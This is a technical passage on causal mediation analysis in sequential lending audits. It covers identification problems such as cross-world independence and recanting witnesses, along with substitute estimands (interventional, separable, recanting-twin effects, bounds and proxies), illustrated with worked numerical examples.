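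*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives a medical example with the same structure, in which a hypothetical gene damages the knee joint and also makes surgical scars worse. The gene slows walking in people who don't have a knee replacement. In people who do, it cannot affect the artificial joint, but the scarring lowers their quality of life. An investigator studying whether surgery improves quality of life through walking speed would find no ordinary confounder, yet the mediation formula could be wrong.

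They also calculated the error for 327,680 combinations of parameters. When quality of life was a yes-or-no outcome, the error in the direct effect was at most 0.04 in either direction at parameter values they considered plausible, but the relative error could be almost 70 percent. When quality of life was continuous, the error could reach about three times the standard deviation of the outcome's noise. The largest errors occurred when the gene strongly changed how surgery and walking speed interacted. In the continuous case, the error vanished without this interaction. The lending example is similar, because the formula would be correct if persuasive members of group 1 gained equally with or without a loan.

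Earlier sections avoided the issue by assuming that the noise terms are independent. This assumption implies cross-world independence when no variable affected by group influences both mediator and outcome. An unrecorded trait that affects both approval and outcome, such as persuasiveness, makes their noise terms dependent. Robins has long worked with a weaker causal model, which assumes independence only among variables that could occur together in one world. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* contrasts the two models and notes that background knowledge seldom helps justify the stronger one.

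### What an experiment can secure

Randomising the cause makes it independent of everything that came before, which satisfies the first part of the no-confounding condition but does not help with the second. Imai and colleagues reanalyse an experiment from 1997 in which 136 students watched one of two news reports on a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The experimenters wanted to know whether the report changed tolerance of the Klan by changing students' concern for public order. They could randomise the reports but not this concern. Conservative students might have cared more about public order and also been more sympathetic to the Klan, whichever report they saw.

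Randomising the mediator as well would solve this problem. If the experiment gives every combination of cause and mediator a chance of occurring, positivity also holds. Consistency depends on clear definitions of both, which randomisation doesn't provide.

*Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) describes cross-world independence as impossible to verify, even experimentally. Suppose that somebody could randomise both group and approval in the persuasion example. The experiment would show that 70 percent of group 1 reach good standing with a loan and 50 percent without one. Another experiment that randomised only group would show that the lender approves half of group 0. The auditor already had these figures, and still could not tell from them whether the people approved in group 0 are those who would benefit from a loan if they were in group 1, because nobody can be in both groups at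 once.

An auditor can sometimes do without it. If belonging to group 1 changed each person's outcome by an amount that did not depend on the mediator, the average of this amount would be the direct effect. Imai and colleagues quote an earlier description of this assumption as "very restrictive and unrealistic", and it fails for our lender because its loans are worth more to group 1. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* considers another option, a baseline characteristic that determines what the mediator would have been. For example, if tap water is contaminated without chlorination exactly when there is a source of contamination upstream, then knowing whether there is a source reveals $M(0)$. In lending, the equivalent would be a characteristic that group does not affect and that completely determines whether a person would get a loan in group 0, but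 few real lenders make decisions that predictably.

The name "sequential ignorability" can also cause confusion because it refers to two different assumptions. In Robins's version, the mediator is independent of the outcome a person would have in the *same* group. Imai and colleagues require it to be independent of the outcomes in both groups, which builds in the cross-world assumption. They describe the mediator as effectively random given the cause and covariates, which sounds like something an experiment could achieve. If a study assumes sequential ignorability, an auditor should check which version it used.

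### The recanting witness

Recording every relevant variable is still not enough if group affects a variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. Pearl noticed in 2001 that some path-specific effects remain unidentified even with independent noise, and invited readers to work out which ones. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, supplied the answer. For a chosen set of causal paths from $Z$ to $Y$, a variable $W$ is a recanting witness if

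1. a path from $Z$ to $W$ belongs to the set,
2. a path from $W$ to $Y$ belongs to the set, and
3. another path from $W$ to $Y$ does not.

To calculate the effect along the chosen paths, $W$ would have to take its value under $Z=1$ on one path and its value under $Z=0$ on the other. $W$ is then called a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who changes their story. No combination of experiments determines the effect if there is a recanting witness, but experiments are sufficient if there is none and the noise terms are independent.

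Avin and colleagues use the AIDS drug AZT as an example. In their diagram, AZT can cause pneumonia, which leads to antibiotics, and headaches, which lead to painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly. Suppose we want the effect of AZT on survival with antibiotics kept at the level the patient would have taken without AZT. Data cannot reveal this effect because pneumonia is a recanting witness: it must occur as if the patient took AZT when it affects survival directly, and as if the patient did not when it affects antibiotics. Data can reveal the corresponding effect for painkillers, since headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

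In a sequential problem, an earlier state has the same role as pneumonia. If the mediator is only the later state $S_2$, we want to count the path $Z \to S_1 \to S_2 \to Y$ but not $Z \to S_1 \to Y$, and $S_1$ is on both. Mittinty and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models*, conclude that such variables are "essentially guaranteed to exist" when researchers measure mediators and outcomes repeatedly, because past values usually influence both. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, encountered the same obstacle when designing AI systems that would not gain from manipulating their users' preferences. They wanted to reward an action only for effects that did not pass through those preferences, but found that experiments could not determine such effects beyond a single time step.

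The obstacle also arises if the mediator is only the lender's decision $A_t$. Standing affects the decision and also affects the reward directly, so it is a recanting witness for the effect of group through decisions alone, which many auditors would like to know.

### Two states and three answers

A minimal example shows how much can depend on the missing information. Let $S_2$ be a copy of $S_1$, and let $Y = S_1 \times S_2$, so the outcome is 1 only if both states are good. The share of people with $S_1 = 1$ is 0.4 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1, and group affects nothing else. We want the indirect effect through $S_2$ alone. In this example we hold the direct cause at 0, as Pearl does, so $S_1$ keeps its group-0 value where it affects $Y$ directly. The effect is

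$$E[S_1(0)\,S_2(1)] - E[Y(0)] = E[S_1(0)\,S_1(1)] - 0.4.$$

The average of the product depends on how each person's state in one group relates to their state in the other.

| Relation between $S_1(0)$ and $S_1(1)$ | Average product | Indirect effect through $S_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One random number determines both | 0.40 | 0 |
| Two independent draws | 0.24 | −0.16 |
| Nobody would be in a good state in both groups | 0 | −0.40 |

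One random number $U$ between 0 and 1 could determine each person's state in both groups, making it good in group 0 if $U$ is at most 0.4 and good in group 1 if $U$ is at most 0.6. Everyone who would be in a good state in group 0 would then also be in a good state in group 1. With independent draws for the two groups, only 60 percent of those people would be. In a third case, all of them would be in a bad state in group 1, and everyone else would be in a good one.

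The observable data are identical in all three cases. In group 0, 40 percent of people have both states good and an outcome of 1, and the rest have both states bad and an outcome of 0. In group 1, 60 percent have both states good and an outcome of 1, and the rest again have both states bad and an outcome of 0. Experiments that set group or either state would also give identical results. Assuming independent noise terms does not help distinguish the cases, because only $S_1$ has any noise.

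Under our earlier definition of the indirect effect, which holds the direct cause at 1, the three answers would be 0.20, 0.36 and 0.60. The direct effect would then be 0, −0.16 or −0.40, and the total would always be 0.2. Avin and colleagues prove their result with a similar pair of models. In both, changing the cause lowers the share of people with $W=1$ from two thirds to one third. The change reverses $W$ for everybody in one model, but for only a third of people in the other.

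An auditor could choose among the answers by making a further assumption. The answer is zero if everyone who would have a good state in group 0 would also have one in group 1. For a continuous state such as a credit score, Andrews and Didelez mention the assumption that people would keep the same rank in either group, which would determine $S_1(1)$ from $S_1(0)$. The problem would also disappear if $Y$ were $S_1 + S_2$, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts are related. The effect would then be 0.2 in all three cases. A linear model can therefore give a precise answer that comes from its functional form.

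Wu and colleagues warn against the related mistake of drawing a potential value separately when it appears twice in a nested counterfactual. Both instances must have the same value for a given person. In our example, simulating group 0 with separate draws of $S_1(0)$ for the direct path and the path through $S_2$ would give an average outcome of $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ instead of 0.4.

The lender's decisions can produce the same ambiguity. Under the original lending formula, the effect of group through the first decision alone, with everything else at its group-0 value, is $0.1 \times 0.12 = 0.012$. We can calculate this because the formula does not multiply standing by approval. If loans in group 0 helped only people already in good standing, the effect could be anything from −0.024 to 0, depending on how many people would be in good standing whichever group they were in.

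### Treating state and action as one mediator

The per-step split in the earlier section avoids this problem by using the pair $(S_t, A_t)$ as the mediator. Every path from $Z$ to the reward through $S_t$ or $A_t$ then counts as indirect, and only the arrow from $Z$ to the reward counts as direct, so no variable between them lies on both kinds of path. Earlier states don't reintroduce the problem, because by the Markov property they can affect the reward only through the current state and action. In the two-state example, using $S_1$ and $S_2$ together as the mediator gives a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 0.2, however the two groups' states are related.

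The drawback, as at the lender's first decision, is that the indirect effect mixes standing with decisions. *Balancing Weights for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2025) notes that identifying effects for two ordered mediators does not generally recover the natural effects through one of them.

We can, however, divide the joint indirect effect by where group first has an effect. Mittinty and Vansteelandt count as indirect only the paths on which the cause affects the mediator directly, and assign paths through earlier variables elsewhere. For the lender's second decision, the indirect effect is 0.114 if we hold the direct cause at 0. Of this, 0.066 comes from the better job market and loan terms that group 1 had at the first step, and 0.048 comes from its better start. This division has no recanting witness because each part begins with a different arrow out of $Z$ and then follows the same paths.

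### A record that leaves something out

The recorded state must have the Markov property. Suppose past loans helped some borrowers build savings, which the records omit. Half of group 1 but 30 percent of group 0 have savings, because the lender approved more of group 1 in the past. Savings add 0.2 to the chance of good standing at the next step. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume savings are unrelated to current standing and the lender cannot see them. People with the same standing, savings and decision fare equally well in both groups, so the dynamics are fair.

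An auditor who compares people with the same recorded standing and decision will still find that group 1 does better by $0.2 \times (0.5 - 0.3) = 0.04$. This gap is a delayed effect of earlier lending, but it looks like a direct effect of group and therefore like unfair dynamics. Adding savings to the state would move the 0.04 from the direct effect to the indirect effect.

If savings also influence standing, they become a hidden recanting witness, because they affect the outcome both through recorded standing and by an unrecorded route. Wu and colleagues show that two proxies can sometimes stand in for the hidden variable. Among people in the same group with the same savings, the first proxy must be unrelated to the later mediator and the outcome. Among people with the same savings, the second must be unrelated to group, the later mediator and the first proxy. An auditor might try a record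 of prompt utility payments and a survey question about emergency funds. If the hidden variable has five levels, each proxy needs at least five. Even then, the method recovers only the part of group's effect that runs directly from group to the later mediator and then to the outcome. The auditor also has to use outside knowledge to argue that the proxies meet the independence conditions.

A simpler check can reveal that the recorded state is missing something. If the state is complete, older standings and decisions should not help predict the next standing once we know the current standing, decision and group. In the savings example they would help, because people with earlier loans are more likely to have savings. Passing the check does not prove the state is complete, since an omitted variable may be unrelated to anything in the older records.

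Similarly, a policy audit that used only logged standings would miss the part of the policy's effect that passes through savings, and so would underestimate how much past lending still matters.

### Records of people who applied

Lenders keep records of applicants, and people decide whether to apply partly based on their prospects. Suppose everyone has the same standing, the lender approves every applicant, and group affects only the decision to apply. Half of each group has a job offer, which raises the chance of good standing from 0.3 to 0.7. Everyone in group 1 applies. In group 0, where people expect a refusal, everyone with an offer applies but only a quarter of the others do.

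Among applicants, 80 percent of group 0 and 50 percent of group 1 have a job offer. In group 0, 62 percent of applicants end up in good standing, compared with 50 percent in group 1, so an auditor would find a direct effect of −0.12 when the true effect is zero. Group and job offers are unrelated in the town as a whole, but they are related among applicants because both influence who applies. The bias could conceal real discrimination against group 0, since people discouraged from applying by that discrimination are missing from the data. The auditor can correct the bias by recording job offers or by collecting outcomes for everyone in the town.

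Selection continues after the first application. Refused applicants may go to another bank, leaving mostly approved applicants in the later records. A randomised comparison of two policies also has this problem if one policy drives more people away. Díaz and colleagues treat staying in the study as another variable to set at each step, and define effects for a world in which nobody drops out. Their approach requires the recorded history to contain everything that affects both dropping out and the outcome. If people leave because they have lost a job, and the records do not show it, the estimates remain biased.

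### Groups that share a budget

Writing a person's outcome as $Y(z,m)$ assumes that it depends only on their own group and mediator. This fails when applicants compete for a limited number of loans, because one person's outcome then depends on the other applicants, which statisticians call interference. Suppose 100 people from each group apply to a lender that has 100 loans and gives them first to people in good standing. Group 0 has 40 such people and group 1 has 60, so these 100 people get all the loans.

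If a single member of group 0 had belonged to group 1, their chance of a loan would have risen from 40 percent to about 60 percent. If everybody in group 0 had been given group 1's standings, 120 people in good standing would have competed for the 100 loans, and each group would have received 50. The effect of group membership on approval is therefore about 20 percentage points when one person changes but 10 when the whole group does. In the second case, members of group 1 would also have lost loans even though nothing about them had changed. Before defining a natural effect, an auditor has to decide whether the question is about changing one person or the whole group.

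Interference can also ruin an experiment on policies. Suppose the auditor randomly assigns half of the 200 applicants to a policy of never lending and leaves the other half under the usual rule. The lender still has 100 loans, so it can approve all 100 people in the second half. The experiment would then measure the effect of approving everyone, which the lender could not do for the whole town.

One remedy is to randomise whole branches, each with its own budget, and treat each branch as one unit. The auditor would then follow the standings of all the branch's applicants together. This makes the counterfactuals meaningful again, but a bank with 40 branches provides only 40 units, however many customers it has.

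### Conditions for each audit

The table compares a group audit, which varies the group while holding the policy fixed, with a policy audit, which varies the policy while holding the group fixed. In the group audit, the mediator is the current state and action together. In the policy audit, "experiment" means an experiment that includes the hybrid run.

| Condition | Effect of group through the state | Effect of the policy through the state |
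|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Needed | Needed |
| No unrecorded common cause of the cause and later states or outcomes | Needed; nobody can randomise group membership | Needed for logged decisions; an experiment secures it |
| No unrecorded common cause of mediator and outcome | Needed | Needed for logged data, but not for an experiment |
| Positivity | Any state and action found in group 0 must also occur in group 1 | In each group, the data must include every action that either policy might take in the states it reaches |
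| Cross-world independence | Needed | Not needed if earlier decisions affect the outcome only through the recorded state |
| No recanting witness | Satisfied if the recorded state is complete | Satisfied if the recorded state is complete |
| Complete recorded state | Needed | Needed to say that an effect passed through the recorded state; an experiment can measure the total effect of earlier decisions without it |
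| No selection related to prospects | Needed | Needed; an experiment does not prevent people from dropping out |
| No interference between people | Needed, unless the unit is a whole pool of applicants | Needed, unless the unit is a whole branch or pool |

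## Effects that can be estimated when natural effects cannot

Because standing is a recanting witness, the natural effect of group through the lender's decisions alone generally cannot be estimated from data. Most substitutes replace each person's own counterfactual mediator with a random draw, which makes the effect possible to estimate but changes its meaning. Others make a further assumption or give a range of values instead of a single number.

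### Decisions by lottery

Suppose we gave the members of group 1 decisions drawn at random from those the lender made about group 0, and left everything else about group 1 alone. If $G(0)$ is the random sequence of decisions, the average outcome would be $E[Y(1,G(0))]$. Interventional effects use such draws where the natural effects use $M(0)$ and $M(1)$:

$$\text{direct} = E[Y(1,G(0))] - E[Y(0,G(0))], \qquad \text{indirect} = E[Y(1,G(1))] - E[Y(1,G(0))].$$

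VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Mediation Analysis with Time-Varying Exposures and Mediators*, gave a formula for causes and mediators that change over time, which they named the mediational g-formula. For two lending decisions, where $Y$ is the standing after the second, it is

$$E[Y(z,G(z^*))] = \sum_{a_1,a_2} \varphi_z(a_1,a_2)\, \lambda_{z^*}(a_1,a_2),$$
$$\varphi_z(a_1,a_2) = \sum_{s_1,s_2} E[Y \mid z,s_1,a_1,s_2,a_2]\, P(s_2 \mid z,s_1,a_1)\, P(s_1 \mid z),$$
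$$\lambda_{z^*}(a_1,a_2) = P(A_1=a_1, A_2=a_2 \mid Z=z^*).$$

Here $\varphi_z$ is the average outcome in group $z$ if everyone in the group received decision $a_1$ and then $a_2$, and $\lambda_{z^*}$ is the share of group $z^*$ that received that sequence. An auditor with baseline covariates would apply the formula within each subgroup they define, such as each age group, and average the results.

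The lender approves 44.0 percent of group 0 in the first decision and 44.2 percent in the second, compared with 56.0 and 59.1 percent of group 1. If a lottery gave group 1 decisions drawn from group 0's, 64.0 percent of its members would be in good standing after two decisions, compared with the actual 67.9 percent. The indirect effect through the two decisions is therefore 0.039, and the direct effect is the remaining 0.234 of the 0.273 gap. Here the lottery gives the same answer as the natural effect, because the lending formula does not multiply standing by approval and the averages depend only on the approval rates.

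The formula does not require cross-world independence, because the draw is independent of everything else about the person who receives it. It still requires consistency and positivity, and the recorded history must contain every common cause of group and decisions, of group and outcome, and of decisions and outcome. A lender that secretly looked at savings would bias this estimate, just as it would bias an estimate of a natural effect.

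Díaz and colleagues extend the method to a cause that changes over time, such as a yearly offer of debt counselling, with covariates recorded both before and after each mediator. The result is again a sum of $\varphi \times \lambda$ over all possible sequences of mediator values. The auditor calculates $\varphi$ by averaging over the histories that would arise under one sequence of causes, and $\lambda$ by averaging over those that would arise under the other. Díaz and colleagues applied the method to a trial of two medications for opioid addiction, with craving measured weekly for four weeks as the mediator. The mediator must have a limited number of categories, and the number of terms in the sum grows quickly as time points are added, with 4,096 possible sequences for twelve monthly yes-or-no decisions.

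### Decisions that follow the borrower's own history

A lottery ignores how a borrower is doing. Zheng and van der Laan (2017), in *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Time-varying Mediators and Exposures*, instead draw each mediator from its distribution among people with the same history so far. In the lending example, a member of group 1 who reaches good standing receives the decision that the lender would give to a member of group 0 in good standing with the same record. For two decisions,

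$$E[Y(z,\Gamma(z^*))] = \sum_{s_1,a_1,s_2,a_2} E[Y \mid z,s_1,a_1,s_2,a_2]\, P(a_2 \mid z^*,s_1,a_1,s_2)\, P(s_2 \mid z,s_1,a_1)\, P(a_1 \mid z^*,s_1)\, P(s_1 \mid z).$$

Zheng and van der Laan illustrate the difference with a programme for people with diabetes. The programme teaches patients more about the disease and makes appointments with nutrition counsellors easier to schedule. Patients may then attend more counselling by two routes: because booking is easier, or because they have learned why counselling matters. In the conditional version, only the first route is part of the indirect effect through counselling. The second is part of the direct effect, although it also passes through counselling.

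For our lender, the conditional version gives an indirect effect of zero, because the lender treats people with the same standing alike. The direct effect is the whole 0.273. If the lender also added 0.1 to the approval chance of everyone in group 1, the indirect effect would be 0.030. The conditional version measures unequal treatment of people with the same recorded history, while the lottery version also includes differences in approval rates that result from differences in standing. If postcode were part of the recorded history, an auditor who used only the conditional version could fail to detect that a lender used postcode as a proxy for group.

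The direct and indirect effects in the conditional version always add up to the ordinary total effect, which lottery draws do not guarantee. The conditional version also works when people die or leave during the study, whereas a lottery could assign a living patient the mediator value of somebody who had died, as Zheng and van der Laan point out. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, adds that with a single cause, the conditional version has the same formula as a path-specific effect. That effect covers the route on which the cause influences the mediator directly, the same route that Mittinty and Vansteelandt count as indirect. An auditor who accepts independent noise terms can therefore interpret the result as a path-specific effect, and an auditor who does not can still interpret it as the result of a random assignment.

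Estimating these effects requires a stronger form of positivity, in which histories that occur in one group must also occur in the other. If only members of group 1 ever have two approvals followed by a default, we cannot learn from the records how the lender would treat a member of group 0 with that history.

### The two-state example again

In the two-state example, $S_2$ is a copy of $S_1$, $Y = S_1 \times S_2$, and the share of people with $S_1=1$ is 0.4 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1. We again want the effect through $S_2$ alone, with $S_1$ at its group-0 value where it affects $Y$ directly. If we draw $S_2$ by lottery, the effect is

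$$0.4 \times 0.6 - 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.08.$$

If we draw $S_2$ given $S_1$, it copies $S_1$ in either group, so the effect is 0.

| Relation between $S_1(0)$ and $S_1(1)$ | Natural effect | Lottery draw | Draw given $S_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random number determines both | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Two independent draws | −0.16 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Nobody would be in a good state in both groups | −0.40 | 0.08 | 0 |

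The substitutes avoid the identification problem because they do not depend on the relation between the two groups' states. However, the value 0.08 lies outside the range of possible natural effects and has the opposite sign to most of them. The lottery breaks the link between the two states, so the average outcome in group 0 falls from 0.4 to 0.16 before we change anybody's group. The total effect under lottery draws is $0.36 - 0.16 = 0.2$, which equals the ordinary total only because 0.4 and 0.6 add up to 1. With shares of 0.3 and 0.6, the lottery total would be 0.27 and the ordinary total 0.30.

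We could calculate the 0.08 only because we know the equation for $Y$. The lottery creates people with a good $S_1$ and a bad $S_2$, but the records contain none. An auditor would need an experiment that set $S_2$, or a process in which $S_2$ sometimes differed from $S_1$.

### The objection that nobody need be affected

Suppose one random number determines each person's state in both groups. Then, with group held at 0, changing $S_2$ from its group-0 value to its group-1 value affects no one, because anyone with a good $S_1(0)$ also has a good $S_2(1)$, and for everyone else the product is zero whichever value $S_2$ takes. The lottery version still gives 0.08.

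Miles turned this kind of discrepancy into a general objection. He argues that an indirect effect should be zero whenever no individual's outcome changes because their mediator changes, and calls this the sharp null criterion. Natural effects satisfy it, but interventional effects with lottery draws do not, even when the noise terms are independent.

Miles's condition is stricter than the one our two-state example meets, because it must hold with the cause at either value. In that example, a fifth of people would be affected with group held at 1. A lending example can meet the full condition. Suppose nobody in group 0 has a steady job but half of group 1 does. The lender approves 80 percent of applicants with a steady job and 20 percent of those without, whatever their group. People with a steady job end up in good standing with or without a loan. In group 1, people without a steady job end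 up in good standing only if they get a loan. In group 0, everybody ends up in bad standing, even those who get a loan, because the terms are so bad.

Group membership changes the lender's decision only for people who would have a steady job in group 1, and a loan makes no difference to them. Group membership therefore affects nobody's outcome through approval. Yet the approval rates are 50 percent in group 1 and 20 percent in group 0. If we gave out loans in group 1 by lottery, raising the rate from 20 to 50 percent would help the half without steady jobs, so the interventional indirect effect is $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. Miles's counterexample has the same structure, and the false effect can be arbitrarily close to $0.25$ or $-0.25$.

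Miles applies the point to a study of HIV patients in Nigeria that compared two drug regimens. It estimated that differences in how regularly patients took their pills changed the risk of treatment failure by 0.14 percentage points. Miles writes that even if this figure were exactly right, without further assumptions an interventional effect of that size would not be evidence that the regimen affected any patient's outcome through pill-taking.

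### What the defenders reply

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen had anticipated this objection in a passage that Miles quotes. They say the problem arises only in "extremely unusual settings", where the people whose mediator responds to the cause are entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles answers that ruling out such settings requires an additional assumption. With that assumption, a nonzero interventional effect would show that mediation exists, but its sign could still be wrong, even if the mediated effect had the same direction for everyone.

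In lending, complete separation is unlikely, but partial separation is plausible. Lenders prefer applicants with secure finances, whose prospects may depend least on a loan. An interventional effect could then greatly overstate how much the extra approvals helped the people who got them.

Another reply is that interventional effects answer a practical question. *Mediation effects that emulate a target randomised trial* (2019) describes a policymaker who can act on only one of several mediators and wants to know which would bring the most benefit for the money. The effects then correspond to the arms of a trial that somebody could in principle run. Dolmatov and colleagues prefer interventional effects for this reason and because these effects do not require cross-world independence. In our lending example, group 0 would gain 0.020 if it received loans by lottery at group 1's rates. An auditor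 can use this figure whether or not any borrower's present standing results from mediation.

This reply is strongest for studies of disparities. Miles describes a version by VanderWeele and Robinson that measures how the outcomes of a disadvantaged group would change if its mediator had the same distribution as in the advantaged group. This version never changes anyone's group. Miles accepts that such quantities are useful and objects only to presenting them as the mechanism by which group membership affects people.

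He also shows that the natural and interventional effects coincide if the cause and mediator do not interact, or if the recanting witness and mediator do not interact and the noise terms are independent. But in these cases the data also identify the natural effect, so the interventional effect has no clear advantage as a measure of mediation.

### Splitting the cause

Robins and Richardson avoided cross-world counterfactuals by splitting the cause into parts that somebody could change separately. In their example, smoking exposes people to nicotine and to other substances. Suppose nicotine affects the heart only by raising blood pressure, and the other substances do not affect blood pressure. A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would then show the effect of smoking without its effect on blood pressure. If there is also no unrecorded common cause of blood pressure and heart attacks, Pearl's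 mediation formula predicts the result of this trial from existing data, in which smokers receive both components and non-smokers receive neither.

Statisticians call the results separable effects. They satisfy Miles's criteria and, unlike natural effects, could be checked by an experiment. The auditor has to defend the claim that each component acts only along its own route.

It is unclear how to divide group membership into components. An experimenter can change the name on a loan application, which changes the group the lender perceives but not the applicant's finances. This isolates one component and one causal route. Other differences between groups, such as schooling, family wealth and neighbourhood, influence both credit standing and what happens afterwards. There is no known equivalent of the nicotine-free cigarette that would remove their influence on credit standing and keep their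 other effects.

The lending model is more convenient because group enters it in three places: the starting standings, the job market and the loan terms. Giving group 0 group 1's starting standings would raise its share in good standing after one decision by 0.092, as before. The 0.144 from giving it group 1's dynamics splits into 0.1 for the job market and 0.044 for the loan terms. Each figure is the effect of something a government or a bank could try to change, not the effect of "being in group 1".

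Splitting the cause does not remove the recanting witness. In the two-state example, we still have to decide which component sets $S_1$. The component assigned to the route through $S_2$ has an effect of 0.2 if it sets $S_1$, and an effect of 0 if the other component does. If both components influence $S_1$, the existing data do not determine its effect.

### Recanting twins

Díaz proposed another substitute in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022). It replaces the recanting witness on one of its two routes with a twin, a random draw from the witness's distribution, while other variables keep their natural values.

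If $W$ is the witness and $M$ the mediator, group can affect the outcome along four routes: $Z \to Y$, $Z \to W \to Y$, $Z \to W \to M \to Y$ and $Z \to M \to Y$. With independent noise, data identify the natural effects along the first and last routes, and the twin effects equal them. The other two routes conflict at $W$. If $T(0)$ is a fresh draw from the distribution of $W(0)$, the twin effect for the route through both $W$ and $M$ is

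$$E[Y(0, T(0), M(1, W(1)))] - E[Y(0, T(0), M(1, W(0)))].$$

In the two-state example this is $0.4 \times 0.6 - 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.08$, the same as with lottery draws. The effect along $Z \to S_1 \to Y$ is 0.12. In general, the four twin effects do not add up to the total. A fifth term makes up the difference. It is zero if $W$ does not confound the mediator and outcome, but it can also be zero when $W$ does, as in this example, so a zero does not rule out confounding by $W$.

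Twin effects have an advantage over lottery draws because each is zero if its route affects no one. They also have the right sign if the route works in the same direction for everyone. With a single random number, the 0.08 does not violate the guarantee of a zero effect, because the route would matter to a fifth of people if $S_1$ had its group-1 value where it affects $Y$ directly.

Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, examined what happens when a route helps some people and harms others. They compared twin effects with natural effects in simulations where they knew both. They varied how strongly the cause affected the witness, how strongly the witness affected the mediator, how the two interacted, and the correlation between $W(0)$ and $W(1)$. For a continuous mediator, the table gives the percentage of settings in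 which the two kinds of effect disagreed.

| Witness and outcome | Ranking of the four routes | Sign, $Z \to W \to Y$ | Sign, $Z \to W \to M \to Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continuous | 37.5 | 8.1 | 18.8 |
| Yes-or-no witness, continuous outcome | 59.7 | 13.1 | 23.3 |
| Continuous witness, yes-or-no outcome | 47.8 | 27.5 | 18.4 |
| Both yes-or-no | 56.2 | 24.1 | 36.7 |

The abstract gives 56 percent as the highest disagreement in ranking, but the results give 59.7 percent. At either rate, an auditor who used twin effects to decide which route to tackle first could often choose the wrong one. Le and colleagues did not base their parameter values on any real application, so the percentages do not measure how often this would happen in practice. In the settings where both witness and outcome were yes-or-no, the sign errors mostly involved differences below 0.05.

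Disagreements became more common as the correlation between $W(0)$ and $W(1)$ became more negative. No data can reveal this correlation. The fifth term did not predict disagreements.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Le and colleagues also derive limits that an auditor can calculate from data on the distance between the twin and natural effects. In the two-state example, their upper limit for the route through $S_2$ is 0.52. The actual distance is between 0.08 and 0.48, so the limit is correct but too loose to be reassuring. Their lower limit on the combined distance for the two conflicting routes is zero here. The twin effects for those routes add up to 0.2, and so do the natural effects, so errors that cancel between the routes do not show up in the totals.

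### Reporting a range

An auditor can also keep the natural effect as the target and report every value consistent with the data. In the two-state example, the natural effect through $S_2$ lies between −0.40 and 0, because the share of people who would be in a good state whichever group they belonged to can be anything from 0 to 0.4. With the direct cause held at 1, the range is 0.2 to 0.6. These ranges are wide, but they rule out a positive effect in the first case and a negative one in the second.

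Robins and Richardson, among others, have derived such bounds for cases where cross-world independence may fail. In the earlier example of the persuasive borrowers, the data are consistent with any natural direct effect between −0.3 and 0.5, and a larger sample would not narrow this range. The true value is 0.2, and the mediation formula gives 0.1.

Outside knowledge can narrow the range of possible effects. In the two-state example, the effect is exactly 0 if belonging to group 1 never worsens anybody's first state. An auditor who believes only that at least 30 percent of people would be in a good state whichever group they belonged to can report an effect between −0.10 and 0. *Mediation analysis in longitudinal intervention studies with an ordinal treatment-dependent confounder* extends this approach from a witness with two levels to one with three. It studies a lifestyle programme, with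 weight as the mediator and other lifestyle changes as the witness. For each set of people with the same baseline characteristics, the analyst has to choose one number that fixes how the witness's two potential values are related. An auditor could vary this number and show how the conclusion changes.

### Two proxies for a hidden witness

Unlike all the point estimates above, the two-proxy method of Wu and colleagues does not require the auditor to have recorded the witness. In the example with savings as the hidden witness, let $V$ be the record of prompt utility payments and $W$ the survey answer about emergency funds. The method estimates the average outcome group 0 would have if group directly influenced the later mediator $M$ as it does in group 1, while savings stayed at their group-0 level.

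The method uses "bridge functions", which give each survey answer a value so that the average value at every level of savings equals the chance of good standing. Suppose 80 percent of people with savings and 20 percent of people without say they have emergency funds, and the chance of good standing is 0.7 with savings and 0.3 without. If a "yes" counts as 0.833 and a "no" as 0.167, the averages are $0.8 \times 0.833 + 0.2 \times 0.167 = 0.7$ for people with savings and 0.3 for people without. The auditor cannot see who has savings, but can find the values for "yes" and "no" by comparing people who pay their bills promptly with people who do not.

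With a mediator, the auditor does this twice and then takes an average:

1. Find $h_0$ such that $E[Y \mid V, M, Z{=}0] = E[h_0(W,M) \mid V, M, Z{=}0]$.
2. Find $h_1$ such that $E[h_0(W,M) \mid V, Z{=}1] = E[h_1(W) \mid V, Z{=}1]$.
3. Average $h_1(W)$ over group 0.

Subtracting group 0's actual average outcome from the result gives the path-specific effect.

The proxies must vary enough with savings for these equations to have a usable solution. If 55 percent of people with savings and 45 percent of those without said "yes", the values in the simple example would be 2.5 and −1.5, and small sampling errors would produce large errors in the estimate. Wu and colleagues still assume cross-world independence, positivity and no other unrecorded confounding of the mediator, but they allow an unrecorded variable to influence both the hidden witness and the outcome.

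Tests of the method on simulated data used 300 runs for each sample size. With 1,000 people, the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value in 93.0 percent of runs in one set-up and 91.7 percent in the other. When one or both proxies were treated as the witness itself, the intervals contained the true value in only 21 to 34 percent of runs. Every relationship among the later variables was linear and the proxies met the required conditions by design, so these results do not show how the method performs when a proxy slightly violates those conditions.

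That could matter in their application, which uses American survey data on people who attended high school in the late 1990s and after. The cause is a college-preparatory track, the mediator is test scores and the outcome is adult hourly wages. The hidden witness consists of traits such as self-discipline. One set of proxies covers lateness, absence and homework, and the other covers suspensions, fights and arrests. The route through test scores raises wages by \$3.18 an hour (95 percent interval 1.17 to 5.20) when everything else is held at its college-track value, but lowers them by \$3.47 (0.46 to 6.47) when everything else is held at its general-track value.

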